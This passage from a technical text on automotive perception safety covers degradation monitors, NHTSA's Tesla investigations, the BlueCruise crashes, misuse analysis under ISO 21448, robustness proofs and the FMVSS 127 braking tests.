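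With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could be between 79% and 99%. There were no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which Yang and Wang correctly interpret as a rate of at most 3.6% per run. If a run lasts a minute, there could still be about two false alarms an hour. Yang and Wang also defined failure by the rule that the monitor enforces, so the result is weak evidence about dangers the rule doesn't cover. For example, the monitor would not raise an alarm if a person stepped out from behind a van and the model never reported them.

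### How many alerts are right

Degraded conditions are rare, so even a good monitor can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 1% of driving takes place in degraded conditions, and the monitor catches 90% of it with false alarms in 1% of the rest. Of 10,000 minutes, 100 are degraded, and the monitor gives an alert in 90 of them. It also gives an alert in 99 of the 9,900 normal minutes. The share of alerts that are right is therefore

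$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99} = \frac{90}{189} \approx 48\%$$

For nine out of ten alerts to be right, the developers would have to cut false alarms from 1% to about 0.1% of normal minutes. Catching more of the degraded driving would hardly help, because with false alarms still at 1%, only half the alerts would be right even if the monitor caught all of it.

The monitor is still useful. Only 10 of the 9,811 minutes without an alert are degraded, or about 0.1%, compared with 1% of all driving. Whether the false alerts are acceptable depends on how the car responds to them. Driving slightly slower for 99 unnecessary minutes is a nuisance, but if the car asked the driver to take over 99 times without need, many drivers would start to ignore the requests.

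A requirement should limit false alerts per hour of driving rather than per frame. If the monitor judged each camera frame separately and its errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 1% would mean about 356 false alerts an hour.

### What counts as degraded

The calculation requires each minute to be classed as "degraded" or "normal". The developers could define perception as degraded when the model would report fewer than 99.9% of pedestrians by the time the car is 23 metres away. This definition is precise and follows from the hazard, but the car cannot apply it because it has no way to detect which pedestrians the model is missing. The monitor has to infer degradation from sensor data, so its specification has the same kind of gap as the model's.

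Yang and Wang's monitor missed two failures in which the model classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. No rule covered this error, so Yang and Wang propose a new one: a true pedestrian must not be classified as a statue. A tester can check this in a simulator, where the true class is known. In the car, a monitor could apply the rule only if it could recognise pedestrians better than the model does.

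A second monitor that checks the first would have the same problem, and so would any further monitor, unless it relies on something the car can measure directly, such as the light level in lux or a laser reflection from the road surface. These direct checks can detect darkness and blocked lidar beams, but not an unfamiliar kind of clothing.

Monitors are still useful despite the regress. A monitor has a simpler task than the model because it does not have to find each person, and it can err on the side of caution. It also helps whenever its errors differ from the model's. Developers must test for that difference, as they do with redundant sensors.

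### Time for the driver to respond

An alert that requires the driver to act must also come early enough. A car travelling at v m/s needs vt + v²/12 metres to stop if the driver brakes at 6 m/s² after a response time of t seconds. The response times below are illustrative, and a driver who has stopped paying attention will be towards the slower end.

| Response time | Distance needed at 50 km/h | Distance needed at 100 km/h |
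|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 37 m | 106 m |
| 3 s | 58 m | 148 m |
| 6 s | 99 m | 231 m |

In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a driver at 100 km/h who waits for an alert cannot stop in time for a stationary vehicle if the alert comes only when the vehicle becomes visible, even with the shortest response time. The monitor therefore has to warn the driver about the fog before any obstacle is visible.

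Predicting the model's failures ahead of time could help. When Yatbaz and colleagues used their monitor to predict misses 2.5 seconds ahead, its AUROC fell only from 69% to 67%. But some of these misses may have already been under way when the monitor predicted them, and the monitor produced too many false alarms even when it wasn't predicting ahead.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

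The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether a monitor already in customers' Teslas recognises when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warns the driver, as it should. The cars' Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and that the driver must supervise. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced the monitor, which is called a degradation detection system. NHTSA's findings so far are allegations, and it has not concluded that the cars have a defect.

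NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In one crash, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one, by the time it closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes this stage as often the last step before a recall.

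According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If this is right, the monitor failed together with the perception software whose failures it was meant to catch.

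The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under a federal reporting order on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. NHTSA also believes that Tesla may have under-reported crashes because limitations in the company's data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently.

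A timely alert that prevents a crash leaves no crash report, so the investigation started from nine crashes in which any warning had failed. Those crashes cannot show how often the system works, and three out of nine is not the update's detection rate. To calculate that rate, NHTSA would need to know how often FSD drove in poor visibility and how often it warned the driver in time.

Tesla's general position is that the driver is responsible. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026), which covers a separate investigation into traffic violations, reports that Tesla has argued to regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. This argument is somewhat convincing in fog, which the driver can see too, but less so if the driver cannot tell that the software has lost the car ahead. Jalopnik quotes chief executive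 Elon Musk as saying that the cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. Tesla also said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing the camera signal, eliminates the degradation from glare.

Outsiders can check little of this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the case, nearly all of them fully redacted or containing Tesla's requests for redaction.

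### What the regulator asks for

Parts of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, read like an outline of the specification a degradation monitor needs, though the letter prescribes no values. The table pairs some of the letter's questions with illustrative requirements for the pedestrian brake.

| What NHTSA asks Tesla | A corresponding requirement for the example car |
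|---|---|
| How far away can the system detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare? | The model reports pedestrians at 23 metres or more in each condition, or the car gives an alert |
| How long does it take to recognise poor visibility, and then to alert the driver? | The alert comes within one second of the car entering fog |
| In which conditions does the system stay engaged, and in which does it hand over? | Below 100 metres of visibility, the car warns the driver and keeps the brake active |
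| How many true and false alerts did tests produce, and at what threshold? | The monitor catches 90% of degraded minutes, with false alarms in at most 0.1% of normal ones |
| Which conditions can the system not recognise? | The developers list each known gap and say what else protects people there |

The time the car takes to give an alert adds to the time the driver takes to respond. If the alert takes one second and the response takes three, the car needs 72 metres to stop from 50 km/h. NHTSA therefore also asks for the length of each interval between the first sight of an obscured area and the system disengaging, and for Tesla's research on driver reaction times.

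NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether Tesla tested how this affected drivers. It asks about updates that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards. A developer can make false alerts rarer or less annoying, but either change can mean that drivers don't get, or don't notice, a warning they need.

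The question about conditions that the system "cannot recognize" comes closest to addressing the gap in the specification, although Tesla can list only the conditions it knows about. An answer would still show NHTSA where drivers have to manage without a warning, and NHTSA could compare it with Tesla's public claims. In the letter, NHTSA quotes Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and asks whether this matches the system's intended and demonstrated capabilities.

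NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to respond. In mid-October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described EA26002 as an ongoing investigation.

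## Analysing foreseeable misuse

An alert about fog helps only if the driver notices and acts on it. Drivers also use assistance functions in ways the developers did not intend, and ISO 21448 includes such misuse in its analysis if it is reasonably foreseeable.

### Direct and indirect misuse

ISO defines misuse as use in a way the manufacturer or service provider did not intend, and notes that it can result from overconfidence in the system. Direct misuse can itself cause hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, a driver switches on a motorway function in a city, and the car does not react to a stop sign. The misuse is then a triggering condition or part of one, as an environmental condition such as low sun can be.

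Indirect misuse makes hazardous behaviour harder to control or the accident more severe, but does not cause the behaviour. ISO's examples are a driver who falls asleep while a hands-free motorway assistant needs supervision, and a passenger who takes off the seat belt while the car drives itself. In the risk formula for needless braking, direct misuse would raise the rate of the hazardous behaviour, while indirect misuse would raise the probability that nobody regains control or that the injury is severe.

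A safeguard does not change how misuse is classified. Falling asleep is indirect misuse whether or not a driver-monitoring system detects it, so analysts have to list it before they count the monitor as a safeguard. If the monitor then fails to detect it, the monitor's weakness is a separate functional insufficiency.

ISO excludes deliberate alterations to the system, use intended to cause harm, and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls "feature abuse". Some owners have reportedly fooled the driver-monitoring camera with plastic doll heads (Digital Trends, 2026), which falls outside the standard. Reading messages at the wheel is harder to classify. It is deliberate and against the manual, but so is switching on a motorway function in a city, which ISO includes. A workable interpretation excludes tampering and includes anything an ordinary driver might do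 out of convenience or misplaced trust.

The exclusion also depends on the driver's motive. A driver who tapes over the pedestrian brake's camera to stop needless braking is tampering with it, while one who covers it with a parking permit is merely careless. The model misses the same pedestrians in both cases, so the developers need a check for a blocked camera either way.

### From a list of misuses to a tested measure

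Analysts can list misuses with guide words, as they do for vision hazards. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) uses guide words from the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448 to analyse a motorway system that lets the driver look away. The words follow three steps in a person's behaviour. They include "not understanding" and "false recognition" for recognition, "judgement errors" for judgement, and "slip/mistake", "intentional" and "unable" for action.

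Becker and colleagues found ten ways in which a driver could contribute to a hazard. For example, a driver might mistake another system's warning for one from the motorway system, or knock the steering wheel and switch the system off. They found another 12 in the controls and displays, such as a passenger changing the screen so that the driver can't reach the system's controls. They treat a sleeping driver as a triggering event, which the 2022 definitions would class as indirect misuse.

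For each misuse, the analysts then ask what in the design or marketing encourages it, identify where it falls in the chain of causes, choose a measure against it and test that measure with drivers. Three example rows for the pedestrian brake could look like this.

| Misuse | What invites it | Place in the chain | Measure | Test with drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parking permit covers part of the camera's view | Nothing on the windscreen marks the area | Direct: the model may miss a person | Mark the area; detect a blocked view and warn | Do drivers understand the warning and move the permit? |
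| The driver reads messages in town | An advertisement shows the car stopping by itself | Indirect: nobody brakes when the model misses a person | Change the advertisement; monitor the driver's gaze | Do drivers notice a dummy that the car ignores? |
| The driver expects the brake to work at 80 km/h | The display shows the same symbol at every speed | Indirect: the driver brakes too late | Show when the brake is unavailable | Can drivers say whether it is active? |

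Developers have two further measures for functions that steer the car. They can prevent the function from operating outside its ODD, which prevents some direct misuse but does not help if the driver falls asleep inside the ODD. They can also make the car stop under control if the driver does not respond to repeated alerts. The stop must not depend on any action from the driver, because a sleeping driver may not respond to any alert. A car stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle that other cars' assistance systems may fail to detect, so the car should reach the hard shoulder if it can.

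Tests with drivers give weaker evidence than they may appear to. Even if all 60 participants in a test respond to an alert, up to 5% of drivers could still fail to respond, at 95% confidence. Participants also know they are being watched, and most will have used the function for an hour rather than a year.

### What a driver-monitoring camera can recognise

A driver-monitoring camera feeds a second perception model, which turns images of the driver's face into statements such as "looking at the road". Nobody can define "attentive" or "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Labels for attentiveness are also less certain than labels for pedestrians, because an annotator can see where a driver is looking but not whether the driver is thinking about the traffic. Developers therefore specify something they can measure, usually the direction and duration of the driver's gaze.

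Two crashes in early 2024 show what such a specification can omit. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Ford Mustang Mach-Es in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, hit stationary vehicles at night at nearly 120 km/h, killing three people in the other vehicles. Neither the Ford drivers nor the cars braked, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026).

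BlueCruise treated a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road restarted the timer, so the system counted him as attentive although he had watched the road for only one of the five seconds. This was an insufficiency of specification, because the camera had recorded his gaze and the rule was at fault.

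Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, already has stricter rules. It requires monitors to detect when a driver's glances away from the road total 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds. The NTSB calculated that the San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, which exceeds this limit.

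The Philadelphia driver seemed to be looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds, but she was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators had another driver sit in the same position in another Mach-E and look straight at a phone. The monitor consistently classified his gaze as "Front Windshield". Its camera sits on the steering column and cannot see what is between the wheel and the windscreen, so the sensor's performance was also insufficient here. Alcohol had also impaired the driver, and Ford had not designed the monitor to detect impairment or drowsiness.

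Both drivers had received alerts in the last half minute, one of them 8 seconds before the crash. A test should therefore measure whether drivers notice a hazard after they look up in response to an alert, because a test that measures only whether they look up would be too easy to pass. Even a perfect gaze tracker would not detect drivers who look at the road while thinking about something else.

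Ford locked BlueCruise's hands-free mode to mapped motorways, which the NTSB praised because the lock does not rely on drivers to comply. But the lock did not exclude roadworks, and the Philadelphia car was travelling through roadworks at about 43 km/h over the limit. Ford also offers a system that adjusts the car's speed to the limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without that system, which would still have allowed them to exceed the limit by 32 km/h.

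### When the road camera and the driver camera fail together

ISO gives an example of a motorway assistant with two separate triggering conditions. One makes the road sensors fail, so the car follows a wrong path. The other makes the driver camera fail, so the car does not detect that the driver is inattentive. Harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver at the same time.

Suppose the road sensors cause a hazardous output once every 10,000 hours, drivers are inattentive 5% of the time, and the driver camera misses 20% of that inattention. If the three are independent, the rate of hazardous outputs that nobody corrects is

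$$10^{-4}\times 0.05\times 0.2 = 10^{-6}\ \text{per hour}$$

or once in a million hours. Now suppose that the hazardous outputs all occur in a low evening sun. Many drivers are tired on the way home, so 15% are inattentive, and many wear sunglasses, so the camera misses 60% of those. The rate becomes

$$10^{-4}\times 0.15\times 0.6 = 9\times10^{-6}\ \text{per hour}$$

which is nine times higher. The first pair of figures can still be correct as averages over all driving. If the sun is low for only 5% of the time, conditions there hardly affect the averages. The developers therefore have to measure inattention, and how often the camera misses it, in the conditions that make the road sensors fail.

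A developer who describes a limitation in the manual can hardly call the resulting misuse unforeseeable. Sunglasses are a realistic example. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's owner's manual, the camera-based monitoring does not activate if sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes, or if the light is poor. In July 2026, somebody in British Columbia filmed a driver in large sunglasses who was apparently asleep at about 100 km/h, with two children in the car.

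The 20% must also include inattention that the camera detects too late. At 120 km/h, a car travels 167 metres during the 5 seconds that BlueCruise waited before its first alert. A monitor could detect every long glance and still not help a driver who looks away just before the car goes wrong.

### Attention and reliability

The share of drivers who are inattentive depends partly on how well the assistance works. NTSB cites several studies of everyday driving in which people used phones and screens more, and looked away from the road for longer, with steering and speed assistance than without it. It also cites decades of research in other industries showing that people are poor at supervising automation.

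These studies compare assisted driving with manual driving, so they do not show how much attention falls each time a system improves. Attention would plausibly fall because drivers would see hazardous outputs less often and stop expecting them. If one occurs every 10 hours, a driver who uses the assistant for an hour a day would see about three a month and learn to expect them. If one occurs every 10,000 hours, the same driver would see one about every 27 years.

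Drivers who pay less attention can lose much of the benefit of better perception. If hazardous outputs become ten times rarer but inattention rises from 5% to 25%, the rate of uncorrected outputs only halves, from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The car is still safer, but a safety argument based on the old 5% would underestimate this rate by a factor of five.

### The Autopilot investigation

The largest public record of such misuse comes from NHTSA's investigation EA22002 into Tesla's Autopilot, which combines automatic steering with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. NHTSA examined 956 reported crashes and closed the case in April 2024. It excluded 489, for example because the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups. The last column of the table below applies the terms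 of ISO 21448, which NHTSA did not use.

| Crashes | What happened | Place in a misuse analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 211 | The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | Indirect misuse: the driver did not supervise |
| 145 | The car lost grip and left the road, for example in the wet, where Tesla recommended against using Autopilot | Direct misuse: the driver used the function outside its intended conditions |
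| 111 | The driver's own steering switched off automatic steering, while cruise control stayed on | Mode confusion: the driver may not have known that the car had stopped steering |

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could determine how long the hazard had been visible. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that this was at least 5 seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was at least 10 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers 139 metres in 5 seconds, which is enough for a driver who responds within 1.5 seconds to stop. Yet the drivers had satisfied Tesla's monitoring criteria. Drivers could therefore satisfy Autopilot's monitor without supervising the car, the same kind of weakness as in Ford's.

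Like the reports of crashes in poor visibility, these files omit the cases that ended well, so they do not show how often drivers stop paying attention. NHTSA also found that Tesla receives data mostly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. The investigation is good evidence that the misuse was common enough to foresee, but it is not a basis for the 5% used in the calculation above.

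NHTSA also looked at what encouraged the misuse. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and switched its own steering off if the driver persisted, which can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested paused and then resumed. NHTSA also considered that the name "Autopilot" may lead drivers to trust the system too much, while competitors use words such as "assist". This argument is plausible, but NHTSA gives no measurement of the name's effect.

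Statements by executives belong in the same step of the analysis. In December 2025, somebody asked Musk whether drivers could text while using Tesla's FSD. Digital Trends quotes his reply as "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". A developer who lists texting as misuse has to assume that many customers have heard this answer.

### Whether the recall worked

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023. Digital Trends reported that the company did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. However, Tesla wrote in its recall filing, which NHTSA quotes, that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". An online update made the visual alerts more prominent, made automatic steering simpler to switch on and off, and allowed the car to suspend the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

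NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) records that 2,002,587 cars, or 98.6%, had received the remedy by July 2025. This figure does not measure whether drivers paid more attention. NHTSA had already opened a further inquiry into the remedy in April 2024. By then, Tesla had reported 20 crashes that apparently happened after it sent out the update, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Investigates Whether Tesla Autopilot Recall Did Enough*. This count cannot show whether the crash rate rose or fell without the distance the updated cars drove on Autopilot.

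One part of the remedy, meant to reduce confusion, let drivers switch Autopilot on with a single pull of the lever. NHTSA found that this setting was not the default in cars already on the road, and that drivers could turn it on and off, even while driving. Because each driver has to find the setting in a menu, it will reach few of those who are confused.

### The Fairfield crash

Late on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove at motorway speed into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring both officers inside. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep and that FSD was driving, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*.

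Nobody has independently confirmed that FSD was on. If it was, the crash would closely match ISO's example: the car did not respond to the cones, flares and parked vehicle, the driver was not supervising, and the monitor did not wake him or stop the car in time. If FSD was off, the driver simply fell asleep at the wheel, and we can learn nothing about the monitor from the crash. The car's data logs could show whether FSD was on. Until that is known, developers can use Fairfield as a test scenario, but not as evidence of how well FSD or its monitor works.

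### Who is responsible

Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026) quotes the California Highway Patrol's response to the crash: "As the driver, YOU are responsible for your vehicle's actions!" Carmakers argue similarly. Ford pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the two BlueCruise drivers, the journalist Shepardson reported. It also says that drivers are always responsible for adjusting their speed to the road and operating the car safely, according to the news site ArcaMax. The argument is strong in the Philadelphia case, where the driver had been drinking and was speeding through roadworks.

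The argument for attributing the crash to misuse is weaker in the San Antonio case. Ford designed its cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 105 km/h, to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. NTSB found that the owner's manual did not say so. The manual did tell drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but a driver who had seen the car brake for stationary traffic at lower speeds had no reason to expect a change at 105 km/h. NTSB still named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor.

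The opposing view is that the misuse was predictable and better design could have prevented it. NHTSA concluded that the gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes", and that such misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. A Florida jury partly accepted this view in August 2025 in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a 2019 crash involving Autopilot. Digital Trends reports that the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and liable for about $243 million, and that a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The jury evidently thought that Tesla and the driver shared responsibility. Engineers still can't determine from a verdict on one crash how strict a monitor should be.

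The two positions conflict less in a safety analysis than in court, because ISO 21448 covers whether the risk is unreasonable and does not assign blame. If developers know that 5% of drivers will be inattentive, they should include those drivers in the risk calculation even if all of them are breaking the law. The three people who died in the BlueCruise crashes were in other vehicles, so a warning to the Ford drivers could not have alerted them.

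Developers cannot remove all misuse by making the driver monitor stricter. If a car gives an alert after every 3-second glance away from the road, some drivers will switch the assistance off and lose its benefits, and others will look for ways to fool the camera. Developers have to test how many drivers do each, and compare the effect on injuries with that of the inattention the alerts prevent.

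## Where verifiable requirements fail

Ford's driver monitor followed its five-second rule exactly in the San Antonio crash, and the rule was at fault. Requirements for perception models can also fail after developers have verified them. Some describe a property that has little to do with the hazard, and others describe the right property but give testers nothing to compare the output with. A car can pass every test in a standard that covers only a small part of its use. People also get hurt in situations nobody wrote a requirement for.

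### Proofs about small changes to pixels

Much of the research on proving properties of neural networks concerns local robustness. A model f is locally robust at a picture x if it gives the same answer for every picture x′ in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

There are too many such pictures to establish this by testing, but a proof can establish it. A network is a known sequence of additions, multiplications and comparisons, so a program can calculate the range of outputs that a range of inputs produces.

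Consider a toy detector that looks at one pixel of road and one pixel of a person's coat, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It calculates

$$s = 2\max(0,\; x_{road} - x_{coat}) - 0.3$$

and reports a person if s is above zero. With a road of 0.5 and a coat of 0.2, s is 0.3. If each pixel may change by 0.05, the difference between them lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so s lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and the detector is robust. If each may change by 0.1, the road can become 0.4 and the coat 0.3. Then s is −0.1 and the detector misses the person.

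A real network contains thousands or millions of "max" steps. If the calculated range for a step's input includes both positive and negative values, the program has to consider both cases, and n such steps can produce 2ⁿ combinations. Good tools eliminate most of these early, but Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this growth in the worst case. They verified networks for aircraft collision avoidance that each had five inputs and 300 "max" steps.

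Proving that a network is reliable is much harder for images. By 2024, researchers could prove for about 35% of the CIFAR-10 test images that a network would classify them correctly under every change of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. They had trained these networks specially to make the proofs possible, and the networks classified only slightly more than half of the unchanged images correctly.

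Larger networks need a statistical method called randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues used it in 2019 on ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, and certified 49% of ImageNet pictures against changes with a total size of 0.5 (the square root of the summed squares). A change of that size, if spread evenly over the picture's about 150,000 pixel values, moves each value by a third of one brightness level.

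Better tools will raise these figures, but they will not make ε stand for fog. Fog mixes each pixel with the brightness of the fog itself:

$$x' = t\,x + (1-t)A$$

At a visibility of 100 metres, t is about 0.5 for a person 23 metres away. If the fog has a brightness A of 0.8, the coat brightens from 0.2 to 0.5 and the road around it from 0.5 to 0.65. The contrast between them halves, but the person is still visible. To include this picture, ε must be at least 0.3. But a change of 0.15 can turn both the coat and the road the same grey, 0.35, which makes the person invisible. So any ε large enough to include this fog also allows pictures with nobody visible, and no sensible model would report a person in all of those.

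An unusual pose causes the same problem. When someone bends down or raises an arm, some pixels that showed road now show coat, and so also change by 0.3. The toy detector is provably robust for an ε of 0.05, but in this fog its score is exactly zero and it misses the person.

Developers can instead put the fog formula into the proof and let t vary between 0.5 and 1. This is often easier because only one quantity varies. However, the result holds only for the formula, which leaves out how real fog scatters headlamp light and drifts in patches. The proof also applies to only one picture at a time. If the model misses the person in the original picture, a robustness proof shows only that it keeps missing them as t varies.

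These proofs are useful against sensor noise and attackers who alter pixels imperceptibly. An assessor should not accept them as evidence about weather, clothing or posture.

### Requirements without a reference truth

Pavlitska and colleagues derive a safety goal from each of the five limitations of neural networks they list. For poor generalisation, the goal is reliable detection in "diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios". This addresses the hazard directly, but nobody can choose the scenarios to test it. A tester can withhold some recordings from the developers so that they are new to the model, but those recordings still show only situations that somebody thought of or happened to film. "Reliable" must also be defined numerically.

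Two of their other goals are easier to verify. Perception must deliver its output within safety-critical deadlines, which can be tested once someone states the deadlines in milliseconds. Developers must also apply plausibility checks to the output. A check on people's height would satisfy that goal for the pedestrian brake, but it can't detect a person the model never reports.

Testing "detect every pedestrian" requires a record of where the pedestrians really were, although it sounds easier to test than "previously unseen scenarios". Suppose a test contains 10,000 people, and the annotators overlook 100 of them because they are small, dark or half hidden. The model is likely to have trouble detecting the same people.

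| | People | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled by the annotators | 9,900 | 5 |
| Overlooked by the annotators | 100 | 30 |
| All | 10,000 | 35 |

The test counts five misses among 9,900 people, or 0.05%, so the model passes a limit of 0.1% even though its real miss rate is 0.35%. Labelling errors can also make a good model fail. If the annotators had labelled everyone correctly but also marked 20 shop-window mannequins as people, a model that missed five people and ignored the mannequins would have a measured miss rate of 0.25%. To verify a limit of one in 1,000, developers need labels that are wrong less often than that. The original KITTI labels are wrong far more often.

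A second annotator is of limited help, since both will tend to overlook the same half-hidden people. Developers can get a much better reference by placing a dummy at a measured position on a test track, because they then know exactly what was there and when it moved. However, the requirement then concerns a dummy on a test track, and someone has to argue that the result carries over to people on roads.

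### The US emergency braking standard

US regulators defined their pedestrian braking requirement using a test mannequin. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, published in the eCFR as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, applies to cars and light trucks. In each of its pedestrian tests, the vehicle must warn the driver and brake without touching the mannequin.

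| What the mannequin does | Car's speed | Mannequin's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult crosses from the right | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | Day; one version also in the dark |
| An adult crosses from the left | 10–60 km/h | 8 km/h | Day |
| A child crosses from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h | 5 km/h | Day |
| An adult stands in the lane, facing away | 10–55 km/h | 0 km/h | Day and dark |
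| An adult walks along the lane, away from the car | 10–65 km/h | 5 km/h | Day and dark |

These tests are demanding. In the test with the child, the parked cars can hide the mannequin until it is about 2.3 metres from the middle of the car's path, and it covers that distance in 1.65 seconds. A car at 50 km/h is then 23 metres away, so the example car would have to report the child in the first frame. The testers may also pick any speed within the range, which makes it harder for a developer to tune the brake to particular runs.

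The tests are also narrow. They take place on a dry, smooth surface without rain, fog or smoke. Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux and darkness tests at most 0.2 lux, which leaves out dusk and most lit streets. The example car's ODD starts at 10 lux, so all its driving under street lamps falls in this gap. Testers do not drive towards or away from a sun less than 15 degrees above the horizon, which excludes the backlit pedestrian in dark clothes. The tests also leave out people in wheelchairs and people lying on the road.

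The standard also has a general requirement that the brake work for pedestrians at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h, but it applies only under the same conditions, so a car that never brakes for pedestrians in the rain can comply.

Two tests check for needless braking, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. The system must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the driver's braking. Each test is run once with the driver braking and once without. Each run starts five seconds before the car reaches the obstacle, so the four runs observe the car for about 20 seconds in total, whereas the example car needed 750,000 hours without needless braking to show that it met its limit.

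Needless braking can have causes that the two tests do not cover. In comments on a possible rule for heavy trucks, drivers mentioned guardrails on bends and the shadows of overpasses, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. Truck systems differ from those in cars, but the FMVSS 127 tests could not reveal either problem in a car, because the test track has no bends or overhead structures.

NHTSA uses its other powers to address such causes. In the Federal Register (2024), it wrote that manufacturers are responsible for false activations, which it treats as potential defects, and that it would monitor complaints. Koopman and Widen describe this as the agency's general approach, in which it checks compliance with specific tests and otherwise looks for a pattern of losses that it can trace to a defect. It can start looking for such a pattern only after losses have occurred on the road.

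Carmakers had asked NHTSA to let a car pass if it succeeded in five of seven runs, or to allow contact at low speed. NHTSA rejected any contact with pedestrians because it considered hitting a person unacceptable at any speed, and it also left repeated runs out of the rule. The test is strict in that a single contact is a failure, but one clean run is still weak evidence, because a car that hits the mannequin one time in ten would pass a single run 90% of the time.

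NHTSA also observed that makers "design systems to meet whatever thresholds are set". It said no car from its 2020 research had met all the pedestrian requirements because the makers had aimed for lower ones. The explanation is plausible, and at least one of six models from 2023 did meet them all. But if makers design for the test, a pass is weaker evidence of how the car behaves at 10 lux or in rain.

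The standard requires the system to continuously detect malfunctions, including a loss of performance caused by a blocked sensor, and tell the driver, but it includes no test for this. The test procedures cover only collisions and false activation. Even a procedure specified to a tenth of a metre can contain mistakes. NHTSA had to correct an error in the test with the hidden pedestrian six months after it issued the rule, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

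Most makers still have until 1 September 2029 to meet the automatic emergency braking rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031 and adding a procedure for checking malfunction detection. The extension is still only a proposal, despite the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, and the public has 60 days from publication to comment. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that called the proposal "an unnecessary delay".

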